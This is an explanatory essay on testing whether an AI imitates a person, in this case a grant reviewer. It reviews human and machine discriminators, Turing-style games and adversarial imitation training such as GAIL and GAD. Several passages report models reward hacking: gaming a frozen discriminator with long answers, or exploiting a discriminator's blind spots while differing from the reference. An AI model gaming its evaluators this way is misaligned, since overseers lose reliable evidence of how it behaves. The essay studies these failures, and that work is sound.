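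People shown pairs of answers, one from a human and one from GPT-5, picked out the human's only slightly more often than chance. A crude classifier could identify the source more than 90% of the time, so the answers differed in detectable ways that people mostly missed. A tester who ran 100 trials with people would probably have reported that the model passed.

Most of the decline in people's performance between GPT-4 and GPT-5 also seems to come from readout, or how they use the available clues. The feature models lost about six points of accuracy, while people lost more than ten on each task. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and interrogators used that clue well. GPT-5's answers weren't longer than people's, but interrogators kept giving weight to length. Frequent chatbot users were better at finding GPT-5's answers, and relied on punctuation and typing errors instead of length.

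GPT-4's score was negative because it tended to choose the longer answer whether it had to find the AI's answer or the human's. That choice was right for the first question and wrong for the second. A language model can look like a reasonably good discriminator under one wording of the question and fail completely under another. The wording affected people too, even though in a forced choice finding one source means finding the other. The funder should ask its discriminators the question both ways.

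### Typing errors and judgement

GPT-4's answers could be told apart from people's because they were longer, more repetitive and had fewer typing errors. GPT-5's had denser punctuation and, again, fewer errors. These differences had little to do with how anyone understood the stories, and a spell-checker and a light edit would remove much of the contrast.

Zhao and colleagues also kept only answers that earned full marks under the test's scoring rules, so that nobody could identify the human by looking for mistakes. In the GPT-4 comparison, 295 of 400 human answers and 119 of GPT-4's 120 met this standard. This filter removed a difference in substance between the two sets, and the classifier still reached 98.3 per cent on the remaining answers.

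Under these conditions, the funder learns little about judgement from the classifier's accuracy, whether it is 98 per cent or 55 per cent. Suppose the classifier separates the model's comments from the reviewer's with 98 per cent accuracy because the model uses semicolons and she never does. The funder has found a real difference in encoding, but not one it cares about. If someone then removes the semicolons and accuracy drops to 55 per cent, the funder still doesn't know whether the verdicts agree, because a disagreement about control groups would hardly affect the twelve features of prose that the classifier uses.

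The experiment also didn't test imitation, because the researchers had not told the models to write like people. An imitator with that instruction could presumably add a few typing errors. The figures show how much of the available information a human reader can miss, but they don't measure how well a trained imitator could hide that information.

### Asking the discriminator for its reasons

Asking a discriminator to explain its choices is one way to find out whether it is responding to judgement or to details of style, such as semicolons. Zhao and colleagues had every interrogator explain its choice in writing, then compared the explanations with the features that actually predicted the choices.

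GPT-5 named many of the right features but often got their direction wrong. It said that detailed, readable and analytical writing suggested an AI, but it was more likely to judge writing human when it had more of these qualities. On a scale where 1 means the stated and actual uses of the features match and 0 means they are unrelated, it scored about 0.30. People scored considerably higher, although they were much worse at the task itself.

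If the funder uses a language model as its discriminator, the model may be highly accurate, but its explanation that "the second comment is less rigorous" is weak evidence that rigour affected its choice. A better check is to change the feature and see whether the choice changes, as in the design that puts each judgement into both voices. The colleague's account of her own reasons deserves somewhat more trust, but when people had to find GPT-5's answers, the features they named matched those they used no better than chance.

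### Friends, strangers and experts

The funder's colleague knows the reviewer, whereas none of Zhao and colleagues' interrogators knew the people whose answers they read. Guo and colleagues' study of one volunteer's messages suggests how much difference knowing the person makes.

The judges ranked six replies to each prompt, the volunteer's own and five simulated ones. Thirty prompts were everyday chat and thirty asked for opinions. All the simulations used the same small language model. The researchers trained it further on the old messages ("fine-tuning"), gave it relevant old messages as it answered ("retrieval" or "memory"), or did both.

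The simulation that strangers ranked above the real replies had a memory but no fine-tuning, and friends ranked simulations of that kind among the worst. For example, when asked whether they were drawn more to big cities or small ones, the volunteer chose big cities because you meet all kinds of people there. The simulation's reply also leaned towards big cities, but mentioned sometimes wanting the quiet of a small town. A stranger could easily find this thoughtful reply more plausible than a blunt one, whereas friends know whether the volunteer is blunt.

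The system with fine-tuning alone wrote in a suitably casual voice, but dodged the question about cities and asked for the other person's view. Retrieval and fine-tuning together beat retrieval alone in 69 per cent of comparisons and fine-tuning alone in 61 per cent.

Overall, friends preferred fine-tuning alone to retrieval alone, even though retrieval did better on opinions. So even people who knew the volunteer well gave a lot of weight to voice. A longtime colleague of the reviewer might do the same, and favour a model that sounds like the reviewer but approves the wrong applications. With so few people and such a small language model, the result is more a reason for caution than a reliable measurement.

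Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, trained GPT-3 further on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher whose views were public. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model without picking the best ones. For each question, participants saw all five answers and tried to find Dennett's, so guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

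| Participants | Number | Found Dennett's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of philosophy blogs | 302 | 48% |
| Ordinary participants, on five questions | 98 | 24% |

The researchers had expected the experts to get 80 per cent of the questions right. Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* reports that only one participant got nine questions right and nobody got all ten. The experts had the most trouble with the question of whether people could build a robot with beliefs and desires, a subject Dennett wrote a great deal about. On two of the ten questions, at least one of the model's answers got more expert votes than Dennett's.

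A success rate of 51 per cent shows much more ability here than it would in a choice between two answers, because the expert had to pick Dennett's answer over four from the model, any of which might have seemed more like him. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the theory behind d', an expert with this ability would pick the right answer from a pair about 77 per cent of the time.

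Anna Strasser, a co-author of the Dennett study, concludes in *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) that people's ability to tell human from machine text is no longer a reliable way to identify a model's output beyond doubt. That is fair for a single answer, but across many answers the experts could still tell that the sources differed. They averaged about five right out of ten, which somebody guessing would reach only 3 per cent of the time.

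The blog readers scored far above the ordinary participants and only three points below the experts. A general sense of how philosophers argue may have been enough for most of the experts' success. The study had only 25 experts, ten questions and one philosopher, so it can't settle how much close knowledge of Dennett added. The researchers had edited out superficial cues, although one giveaway involving a first name remained. If the same pattern held for grants, an experienced reviewer from another funder could do nearly as well as the colleague. The results for friends and strangers in Guo and colleagues' study suggest the opposite, perhaps because outsiders find an ordinary person's habits harder to guess than a philosopher's.

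### The reference as its own discriminator

Nobody has seen more of the reviewer's judgements than the reviewer, so the funder could ask her which comments are hers. Mitropolsky and colleagues build their generalised Turing test on this idea. The test involves two agents, A and B. A copy of B questions an unknown party, which is either another copy of B or A pretending to be B, and A passes if the questioner can't tell which.

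They ran 2,160 games between nine language models current in early 2026. The table's middle column shows the share of games in which the model, as the imitator, convinced its target, and the last column shows the share in which it gave the right answer as the questioner.

| Model | Success as imitator | Success as discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 75% | 57% |
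| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72% | 77% |
| Grok 4.20 | 57% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50% | 45% |
| Qwen3 32B | 40% | 51% |
| Ministral 8B | 38% | 51% |

Ranking the models by the average of the two columns gives roughly the same order as standard benchmarks. Mitropolsky and colleagues take this as evidence that the game measures something meaningful about capability, but not that it measures general intelligence.

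The most useful finding for the funder is that a model can judge badly even when it is the reference being imitated. GPT-5.4 was by far the best imitator, but as a discriminator it did little better than guessing. It answered "different model" almost every time, so it caught Claude Opus imitating it in 39 of 40 games but recognised a real copy of itself in only 7 of 39. Its accuracy over both kinds of game was about 58 per cent. Opus recognised its own copies in 39 of 40 games, but it also accepted GPT-5.4 as a copy of itself in all 40 games where GPT-5.4 imitated it.

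A human reviewer has some of the same weaknesses. She may disown a comment she wrote on a bad day, or claim one of the model's because it puts her view better than she did. She may also remember the application, which a fresh copy of a language model wouldn't. To avoid this, the tester could wait several months, or show her only the comments, without anything that identifies the project. The set must include comments she wrote, because otherwise nobody would notice if she was rejecting everything.

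### Letting the imitator study its target

An agent may be able to imitate another but not know what to imitate, because it has never met the other agent. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore add a version in which the imitator first questions a *specimen*, a fresh copy of the target. The specimen must leave before the game starts, or the imitator could pass every question on to it.

In theory, being able to question the specimen can decide whether an imitator passes. Suppose every copy of B knows a password and asks for it. An imitator that has never met B will fail, but one that can question the specimen will ask for the password and pass. The reviewer may have habits that work like passwords, such as always citing a particular paragraph of the guidelines. A model could fail because it doesn't know about such a habit, even if it understands how she judges.

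Some imitators did worse after this phase, although they could have ignored what they learned. Ministral's average success against all its targets halved, from 38 to 19 per cent, while Gemini's imitation of Claude Opus became almost impossible to distinguish from the original. In ten transcripts from pairs where questioning had made the imitation worse, the researchers found that the imitator sometimes reduced the specimen to a checklist or a slogan and then overplayed it.

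The grant model could go wrong in the same way if it was trained on too few decisions. If the reviewer complained about control groups in three of only five training decisions, the model might include that complaint in its output for every application.

In another version of the test, any agent can be the discriminator, not just the target. Four models each tried to distinguish other models from their imitators. Claude Opus and Gemini separated the models into a clear order, but DeepSeek and Qwen could not. The number of games was small, but how easily the same imitators were detected depended on which model was the discriminator. If the funder used only a discriminator like Qwen, it could conclude that nearly any model passes for the reviewer.

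### What questioning adds

The Dennett experts read finished answers and could not reply to them, which is why Schwitzgebel and colleagues do not call their study a Turing test. An interrogator who can ask questions can test specific guesses about how the model and the person differ. If the reviewer's colleague suspects that the model favours proposals from large universities while the reviewer favours proposals with pilot studies, she can invent a proposal from a large university with no pilot study and see what verdict it gets. She can then submit the same proposal under another university's name and check whether the verdict changes.

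Mitropolsky and colleagues varied the number of questions. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Opus was right 40 per cent of the time after one exchange and 90 per cent after three or more. When Opus imitated Gemini, Gemini's accuracy rose from 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent over three to five exchanges. These figures rest on few games, but the improvement is large. More questions did not help Ministral, a weak discriminator, which Gemini fooled almost every time.

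More exchanges also provide more evidence, so the improvement may not come from choosing the questions. To separate the two effects, the funder could show the colleague's finished exchanges to a second colleague who didn't choose the questions. If both do equally well, the improvement came from the extra evidence rather than the freedom to ask.

The questions often had little to do with ability. Of the games whose questions Mitropolsky and colleagues could classify, 88.5 per cent included at least one about the other party's identity, style or typical behaviour. About 63 per cent included a substantive question, such as a problem in mathematics or science, but only 7 per cent relied on such questions alone.

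They then told the discriminators to ignore style and identity and to ask at least one substantive question. In another condition, they also asked for difficult questions. The table shows how often Claude Opus detected three of its imitators.

| Imitator | No restriction | Style and identity barred | Barred, with difficult questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 of 40 | 1 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
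| Qwen3 32B | 24 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Ministral 8B | 25 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 24 of 25 |

Ministral was so much weaker than Opus that questions of substance were enough to identify it. Against Gemini, almost all of Opus's success had depended on style or identity. Difficult questions restored some of the lost success against Qwen, but results for most other pairs of models changed little under either restriction.

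This experiment comes closer than most to testing what the funder wants to know. If the colleague can identify the model from its verdicts on hard applications alone, it probably judges differently from the person. If she can do so only when she can also notice its manner, she may be detecting a difference in manner rather than judgement. She might also fail to identify the model because her applications weren't hard enough, as the partial recovery against Qwen suggests.

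### People, language models and trained classifiers

GPT-5 judged written answers far better than people did, but language models don't have this advantage in every setting. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking with nine speech systems, added human-to-human conversations and others that used synthesised voices, and asked 397 participants to decide whether one of the speakers was human. None of the nine systems passed. Listeners took them for human in 7 to 31 per cent of trials, compared with 87 per cent for real English speakers and 70 per cent for real Chinese speakers.

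The researchers then gave the same task to nine AI models that can process audio.

| Judge | Human speech | Speech systems | Synthesised voices | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 84% | 64% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the nine | 58% | 73% | 58% | 63% |
| GPT-4o's audio version | 96% | 27% | 1% | 41% |
| Average of the nine | 62% | 40% | 31% | 45% |
| A judge trained for the task | 95% | 97% | 93% | 96% |

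Two-thirds of the test conversations contained a machine, so a judge that always answered "machine" would have been right 67 per cent of the time and beaten all nine models. When human and machine speech count equally, the nine models averaged 49 per cent, about the same as guessing, and people averaged 72 per cent. GPT-4o's audio version labelled nearly everything human, while another model tended to answer "machine".

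These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge recordings better. The task also differs from the one in Zhao and colleagues' study, where interrogators saw two answers and knew that exactly one was human. A judge that leans towards "human" does badly on single recordings but may still do well on pairs, because it must pick one of the two. So neither study shows that language models are better or worse discriminators than people. The funder has to test its own candidate judge on comments whose source it knows.

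Li and colleagues trained the last judge in the table. They had people rate conversations on 18 qualities, such as stress on important words, use of fillers like "um", and excessive agreement. They then trained an audio model to predict these ratings and used a weighted sum of its predictions to classify the speaker. When they instead trained the model directly on the labels "human" and "machine", it reached only 57 per cent accuracy overall and recognised just 10 per cent of the synthesised voices, which had not been in its training data. Predicting the ratings first raised this to 93 per cent.

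The weighted sum also shows which qualities decided the result. The speech systems were close to people in logical coherence and memory, but could be identified by their flat intonation, weak emotion and tendency to agree too much. Zhao and colleagues found something similar in text, where surface features separated answers that were equally correct.

The funder could borrow the method. Experienced panel members would rate comments on, say, how much weight they give to sample size, how much risk they tolerate and how polished the prose is. A classifier would then work from the ratings, and the funder could leave the prose rating out and see whether the rest still separated the reviewer from the model. The difficulty is the amount of material. Li and colleagues trained their judge on 1,056 conversations, several times what one reviewer is likely to produce, and a quality that nobody thought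 to rate would stay invisible. (A classifier can also work from how a decision came about, such as the order of the steps, if somebody has recorded it.)

A language model can act as the discriminator with little or no training data, and can judge thousands of pairs overnight. But asking one model ten times about the same 100 pairs doesn't yield 1,000 independent trials. The funder should also show it each pair in both orders, since GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first.

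People are slow and expensive judges, and they tire, but they seem to improve with practice. In Li and colleagues' experiment, listeners with the most experience of AI were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for those with the least, while education and gender made little difference. The colleague may know the reviewer thoroughly but have little experience of reading what models write. Before the test, the funder could let her practise on a few dozen comments from both sources, and tell her after each guess whether she was right. She might then stop looking for long sentences and notice, for example, that the model has never objected to a budget.

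## Training a model against the discriminator

The reviewer's colleague would get better at spotting the model with practice. The funder can also train the model to avoid being spotted, by rewarding it whenever a discriminator mistakes its comments for the reviewer's. In *adversarial training*, the discriminator keeps learning at the same time. Training against a discriminator can bring a model closer to the person it imitates, but it can also teach the model to exploit that discriminator's particular weaknesses.

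### The minimax objective

In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the contest as a single quantity that the discriminator tries to maximise and the generator tries to minimise. Let D(y) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that comment y came from the reviewer. The quantity is

average of log D(y) over the reviewer's comments + average of log(1 − D(y)) over the model's comments

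The discriminator raises the objective by giving high values of D to the reviewer's comments and low values to the model's. The model affects only the second term, which it lowers by writing comments that the discriminator rates as probably the reviewer's.

If the reviewer writes a comment with probability p and the model writes it with probability m, the best value of D for that comment is p/(p + m). The table applies this formula to the three rejection comments from the earlier example. Its last column is −log(1 − D) (natural log), which the model tries to maximize.

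| Comment | Reviewer | Model | Best D | Model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The control group is too small" | 50% | 20% | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| "The budget is unrealistic" | 30% | 30% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| "The methodology lacks rigour" | 20% | 50% | 0.29 | 0.34 |

The complaint about control groups gets the highest reward, so training makes it more frequent and the vague comment rarer. Once the model's rates match the reviewer's, D is 0.5 for every comment and all three get a reward of 0.69, so training no longer favours any comment over the others.

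With the best possible discriminator, the whole quantity equals twice the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* minus log 4. This divergence is the average distance of the two sources from a half-and-half mixture of them. It is 0 when the sources are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they never produce the same output. In the example it is 0.066. The divergence is 0 exactly when the total variation distance is 0, so in theory training ends when no discriminator can beat chance.

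That guarantee holds only if the discriminator is the best possible at every step and the generator can produce any distribution. Real training meets neither condition, so a discriminator that returns 0.5 for everything may still be missing a difference between the model and the person.

### Sequences of actions

A verdict on an application is a single decision, but many tasks require a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. The simplest way to imitate an expert at such a task is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a model to predict the expert's action in each situation the expert met. But a small mistake can put the model in a situation the expert never met, where it makes a larger one.

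Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), usually called GAIL, adapts the adversarial game to this problem:

1. The imitator acts on its own, so it meets the consequences of its mistakes.
2. The discriminator trains on situations and actions from both the expert and the imitator.
3. Each of the imitator's actions earns −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate that the expert produced it.
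4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the imitator to collect more of this reward over the whole sequence, and the cycle starts again.

With an ideal discriminator, GAIL minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's and the imitator's distributions over situations and the actions taken in them. It therefore penalises an imitator that keeps getting into trouble the expert avoids, even if the imitator then acts as the expert would.

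The reward can also unintentionally teach a model to prefer longer or shorter sequences. The reward −log(1 − D) is always positive, so an imitator can collect more of it by making the sequence longer, while the alternative, log D, is always negative and favours stopping early. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents on simulated robot tasks to compare such choices. On tasks where better behaviour lasted longer, the positive reward did much better until they corrected for episode length. They suspect that the agents had been learning largely from this bias and not from the expert. If the funder gave its model the positive reward for every sentence, the model might learn to write long comments.

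### When the model cannot do what the person does

A model may recognise good work and still be unable to produce it. For example, the reviewer might often find flaws in a trial's design by working through the statistics. The discriminator learns that such comments are hers, but the model never manages to write one, so the discriminator can always tell the two apart. If all the model's attempts score equally badly, it has nothing to learn from.

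Christiano's answer, in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is to have the human adapt as well. Eva, an AI system, guesses which output came from Hugh, the human, and which from Arthur, another AI system. Arthur tries only to make Eva mistake its output for Hugh's. Hugh tries to make Eva mistake his output for Arthur's, but only by choosing among proper ways of doing the task.

Trained this way, Arthur can learn the "intersection" of its abilities and Hugh's. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, moving is not in the intersection, because they share no way of doing it. More precisely, a task is outside the intersection if Eva can learn to divide all the ways of doing it into a Hugh set and an Arthur set, such that neither Hugh nor Arthur can learn to succeed by any method in the other's set.

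The argument that Arthur will learn everything in the intersection goes as follows:

1. Suppose training has come to a standstill and Arthur still fails at the task.
2. Hugh always succeeds, and Eva can tell success from failure.
3. So Eva can tell Hugh from Arthur.
4. Neither of them can find a successful method that Eva would attribute to the other, or training would not have stopped.
5. So they share no method, and the task was outside the intersection.

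In the grant example, the reviewer might stop doing the statistics in her head and write out checks that the model can also carry out: the number of patients, the size of the effect, and the expected number of dropouts. To do this, she has to know what lets Eva tell her judgements from the model's. Christiano therefore wants Eva's model to be transparent, or Eva to explain its guesses, or at least to give feedback detailed enough for trial and error.

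The second step is the weak one for the funder, because without an answer key Eva may be unable to tell a good judgement from a poor one. The scheme also changes the reference verdicts, because the reviewer is trying to look like a model when she gives them. A model that passes has learned these adapted verdicts, and the funder would have to check that they still match her ordinary ones. Christiano instead wanted to get a task done without any system optimising for results in the outside world.

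### Likelihood instead of a discriminator

The funder could train without a discriminator by rewarding the model for giving a high probability to what the reviewer wrote. Jessica Taylor compares the two approaches on Arbital, using an example in which humans always solve the sudoku puzzles they get and the imitator can't. A discriminator can find an error in the imitator's grid and conclude that no human produced it, which makes the failure obvious in absolute terms.

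This is harder to see from a likelihood score, because nobody knows what score a perfect imitator would get. In the earlier renewals example, an exact statistical copy of the reviewer scored −0.325 rather than 0 because her own verdicts varied. A tester who saw −0.4 could not tell whether the model was poor or the reviewer was unpredictable. The problem is much worse with whole comments, because she could word each one in thousands of ways.

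Taylor also points out that if some efficient program can imitate the human, an imitator can get a good score in the adversarial game by running it. Likelihood training has no such guarantee, because a program that can produce human-like answers can't necessarily calculate how probable a given answer is. But likelihood training doesn't rely on a discriminator, whereas adversarial training leaves a model free to differ from the human in any way the discriminator can't detect.

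A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, so the probability that it gives an expert's answer is a sum over every chain that could have led to that answer. There are far too many chains to calculate this directly, which Cai and colleagues give as their reason for using a discriminator. In their method, RARO, the same language model answers questions and acts as the discriminator, picking out the expert's answer.

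The discriminator can declare a tie, which earns each side a fixed reward. Without this option, it would have to guess when the model's answers were as good as the expert's, and its guesses would produce random rewards that could undo the progress made in training.

RARO beat the best other method that didn't use an answer-checker by 13.7 percentage points on a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, and by 8.2 points on a broad set of mathematics problems. In poetry, with GPT-5 as judge, it raised the win rate against expert poems by 19.1 points. These results show that an adversarial game can teach ability as well as style, but they don't measure whether anyone could still tell the model's answers from the expert's.

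### A teacher model as the reference

The same gap appears in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, which introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation, or GAD, in November 2025. Here the reference is a stronger model, GPT-5-Chat, whose answers the researchers could read but whose probabilities they couldn't see. The discriminator gives every answer a score, and trains to minimise

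−log σ(score of the teacher's answer − score of the student's answer)

where σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the teacher's answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal it is 0.69, and if the student's answer scores 2 points higher it is 2.13. The student trains by reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's score for its answer as the reward.

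Before the adversarial game begins, the student learns to imitate the teacher's answers in a warm-up, while the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. After training, GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer it had written itself. The table gives the scores on 500 held-out conversations, where 50 means parity with GPT-4o's answer.

| Student (Qwen2.5) | Before training | Ordinary imitation | GAD |
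|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7, and the researchers describe the largest student as comparable to it. However, GPT-4o rated how helpful, relevant, accurate and detailed the answers were, not whether they resembled the teacher's. A perfect copy of the teacher would score 51.7 on average, but the largest student scored higher, and its answers averaged 439 tokens (word fragments), a third longer than the teacher's 329. Ordinary imitation scored lower but matched the teacher more closely on two crude measures, since its answers averaged 319 tokens and shared more short phrases with the teacher's.

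The researchers also chose which checkpoint of each student to report partly by its GPT-4o score, which tends to inflate the result. Human raters preferred GAD's answers to those of the other versions more than half the time in almost all comparisons, but the researchers didn't ask them to pick out the teacher.

#### The modes a student can reach

A student is usually smaller than its teacher and can't match everything the teacher does. In a toy experiment, the teacher produced numbers from 0 to 9 that clustered around several peaks, and the student could represent only one peak. Ordinary imitation spread the student's outputs over all the numbers, including those between the peaks that the teacher seldom produced. GAD concentrated them on one peak and left out the rest.

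Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the ideal discriminator in this game scores an answer by the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability of giving it to the student's, plus a constant that depends only on the question. Ignoring the constant, the average score over the student's own answers is minus the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from student to teacher. Orsini and colleagues explain that this divergence penalises an imitator far more for doing things the expert never does than for leaving out things the expert does, which gives the student a reason to stay on one peak.

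If half of the reviewer's rejections are about methods and half are about money, and the model can handle only methods, GAD would tend to train it to write good objections about methods and never mention money. Each comment would look like hers, so a colleague reading them one at a time would probably not notice the omission, as with the model that always uses the same objection.

#### A frozen discriminator

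In one experiment, the researchers gave a student the usual warm-up and trained a discriminator on that student's answers for two passes through the data. They then froze the discriminator, so it stopped learning, and used its scores as the reward.

After about 300 training steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked very little like the teacher's. The discriminator gave these answers high scores because it had only learned to separate GPT-5-Chat from one early version of the student, which didn't write such answers. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. With a discriminator that kept learning, training remained stable for thousands of steps, although the student's answers still ended up longer than the teacher's.

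So a model can keep improving against a discriminator while becoming less like the reference. If the funder had looked only at the frozen discriminator's scores, the training would have seemed successful.

The best discriminator for training a model also differs from the best one for testing it. When the researchers paired the 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator, the student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8. They conclude that the student and discriminator need to be evenly matched. Leaving out the student's warm-up also lowered the score, which they attribute to the discriminator identifying the student's output too easily at first. The funder has no reason to weaken the discriminator it uses to test a finished model.

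### Follow-ups in 2026

Updating the discriminator against the latest student can also make it worse at detecting the faults of earlier versions. Suppose a student used to invent facts and now refuses to answer instead. A discriminator that sees only the refusals is no longer trained to detect invented facts, so the student can start inventing them again. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons and draw half of every discriminator batch from it.

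The pool also makes the rewards more stable. In one of the paper's examples, the teacher takes approach A in 80 per cent of answers and B in 20 per cent, while the current student does the reverse. An ideal discriminator would then give A a reward 2.77 points higher than B's. If recent versions of the student used both approaches equally, mixing in their answers from the pool reduces the gap to 2.01. A still earns the higher reward, but one unusual batch no longer causes such a large correction.

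They measured the discriminator's accuracy on new answers before each of 748 updates. Without the pool, accuracy fell below 50 per cent six times, to a low of 41 per cent. With the pool, it fell below 50 per cent once, to 46 per cent. The deeper dips suggest that the two sets of answers still differed, but that the discriminator was labelling them the wrong way round. The figures come from a single run and reflect changes in both the student and the discriminator.

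Three judging models rated two students on four sets of questions, and the version with the pool scored higher than GAD in all 24 comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average. The experiment is also a check on GAD by a different company. GAD's average advantage over ordinary imitation ranged from 0.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the student and the judge, so it seems real but sometimes very small.

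GAD did much worse on mathematics. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small student on competition problems with GPT-5.2 as the teacher. The student's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American contest, rose from 24.2 to 27.5 per cent with GAD, and to 65.0 per cent with their own method. In that method, a language model compares several of the teacher's answers with the student's and writes a list of weighted criteria. It then checks each of the student's answers against the list without being told its source.

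They argue that a single score shows how good an answer is but not what it lacks. Their own table suggests that this is only part of the explanation, since having the teacher judge the answers without such a list reached 62.5 per cent. A discriminator can separate teacher from student by wording alone, and wording doesn't solve competition problems. (GAD was a rival method in this experiment, and its developers had tested it on general conversation.)

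The criteria might also suit the funder, because the reviewer could read and correct each one. But they cover only what a model can put into words, so they may leave out some of her standards.

### Simulated users and human judges

*DIAL*, unlike GAD and these follow-ups, asked people to tell the imitator from the reference after training. It simulates people who talk to Ash, a mental-health support chatbot, so that developers can find the chatbot's faults without exposing real users to them.

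The simulator starts as a language model trained by ordinary imitation on up to 160,000 real sessions. Each adversarial round then has these steps:

1. The simulator produces new sessions with the chatbot.
2. A new discriminator trains on these and on real sessions, and estimates after every user message whether the session is real.
3. Each simulated message gets a score for how far it moved that estimate towards "real".
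4. For the two worst messages, the simulator writes eight alternatives, and the discriminator scores those too.
5. The simulator trains to prefer the best alternative to the worst, if one made the session look more real and the other less.

The preferences stay fixed within a round, so the simulator has less opportunity to exploit a discriminator's errors than GAD's student had when it trained against a frozen discriminator.

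The table shows how well a newly trained discriminator and four members of the development team could identify the real sessions. The discriminator's results are correlations between its guesses and the truth, where 0 means no better than chance and 100 means perfect. The last column is the share of 100 side-by-side pairs that the team got right.

| Simulator | After 1 message | After 5 | After 10 | People |
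|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 24 | 65 | 80 | 67% |
| Round 1 | 6 | 41 | 58 | 64% |
| Round 2 | 8 | 35 | 51 | 56% |
| Round 3 | 6 | 28 | 34 | 55% |

By the third round people were right 55 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, although with 100 pairs their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 45 to 65 per cent. Their accuracy had fallen from 67 per cent, but a change that large would happen by luck about one time in twelve even if their true accuracy had stayed the same. The discriminator could still clearly tell real sessions from simulated ones, and it did better the more messages it had seen. Its correlation of 34 corresponds to about 67 per cent accuracy, if real and simulated sessions are equally common and it makes both kinds of error equally often. The human result is therefore at least partly due to people missing differences that were present in the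 sessions.

*DIAL* has better evidence that the simulator became more realistic, because it includes a measure that the training did not target. The researchers recorded how often each of 14 chatbots made mistakes with real users and with simulated ones. The correlation between the two rates was 0.53 after ordinary imitation, 0.82 after the second round and 0.78 after the third. Fourteen chatbots are too few to show whether the drop from 0.82 to 0.78 is real, but the improvement over ordinary imitation would be hard to explain if the simulator had only learned to exploit its discriminators. For the funder, a comparable measure might be whether the model's approvals divide money between fields in the same way as the reviewer's.

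### Irrelevant features

Successful training can also make a discriminator less useful for further training. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) describes this in robots that learn from video of human operators. At first, the discriminator can recognise the robot by its clumsiness or by something irrelevant, such as the lighting. As the robot improves, its movements no longer give it away, and the discriminator has to rely on the lighting. The robot can't change the lighting, so the reward no longer helps it learn and its performance gets worse.

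Researchers trained robot arms in simulation, using 100 human demonstrations for each task. An ordinary GAIL agent learned to lift a block but failed when they put two extra blocks on the table, apparently because the discriminator learned where the extra blocks had been in the demonstrations. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) also warns that an imitator trained on such incidental features may settle into behaviour that isn't meaningful.

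To prevent this, Żołna and colleagues collect images from both sources that can differ only in irrelevant ways, such as the first frames of each episode, before the human or the agent has acted. Whenever the discriminator separates these images at least as well as chance, training adjusts it to stop relying on the features it used. With this constraint and a rule for ending episodes early, the agents matched the human operators on four tasks where ordinary GAIL failed.

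The funder could do this with the opening lines of each report, where the reviewer and the model only restate what the applicant proposes. Those lines contain no judgement, so a discriminator that can tell the reviewer's from the model's is recognising writing style. This would be a useful check on any discriminator, whether or not the funder trains against it.

The same discriminator accuracy can mean different things at different stages of training. Early on, 60 per cent may reflect a real disagreement about control groups, while later it may reflect only a difference in punctuation.

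People's habits make it harder to train a model against a discriminator. Orsini and colleagues found that *regularisation*, which limits how closely a discriminator can fit its training examples, helps more when the demonstrations come from people than when they come from another program. Smaller discriminators and slower learning also helped more with human demonstrations. They infer that human idiosyncrasies are easier to overfit. For example, a person may stop to think before acting, and a discriminator can treat the pause as a sign of expertise.

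The researchers used human demonstrations for only two of their ten tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail, and they warn against drawing general conclusions from them. Still, the funder has only a few hundred decisions from one reviewer, and these contain many coincidences. If she happened to reject three applications from the same town, an unrestrained discriminator could learn that the town matters to her, and the model would then learn it too.

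### Testing with a fresh discriminator

Suppose the model differs from the reviewer in three ways: it writes longer sentences, never mentions budgets and favours large universities. The discriminator detects only the first two. Training removes those differences and the discriminator's accuracy falls to 50 per cent, but the model still favours large universities as strongly as before. Because the training selected outputs on which this discriminator fails, its failure is no longer independent evidence that the model matches the reviewer in other ways.

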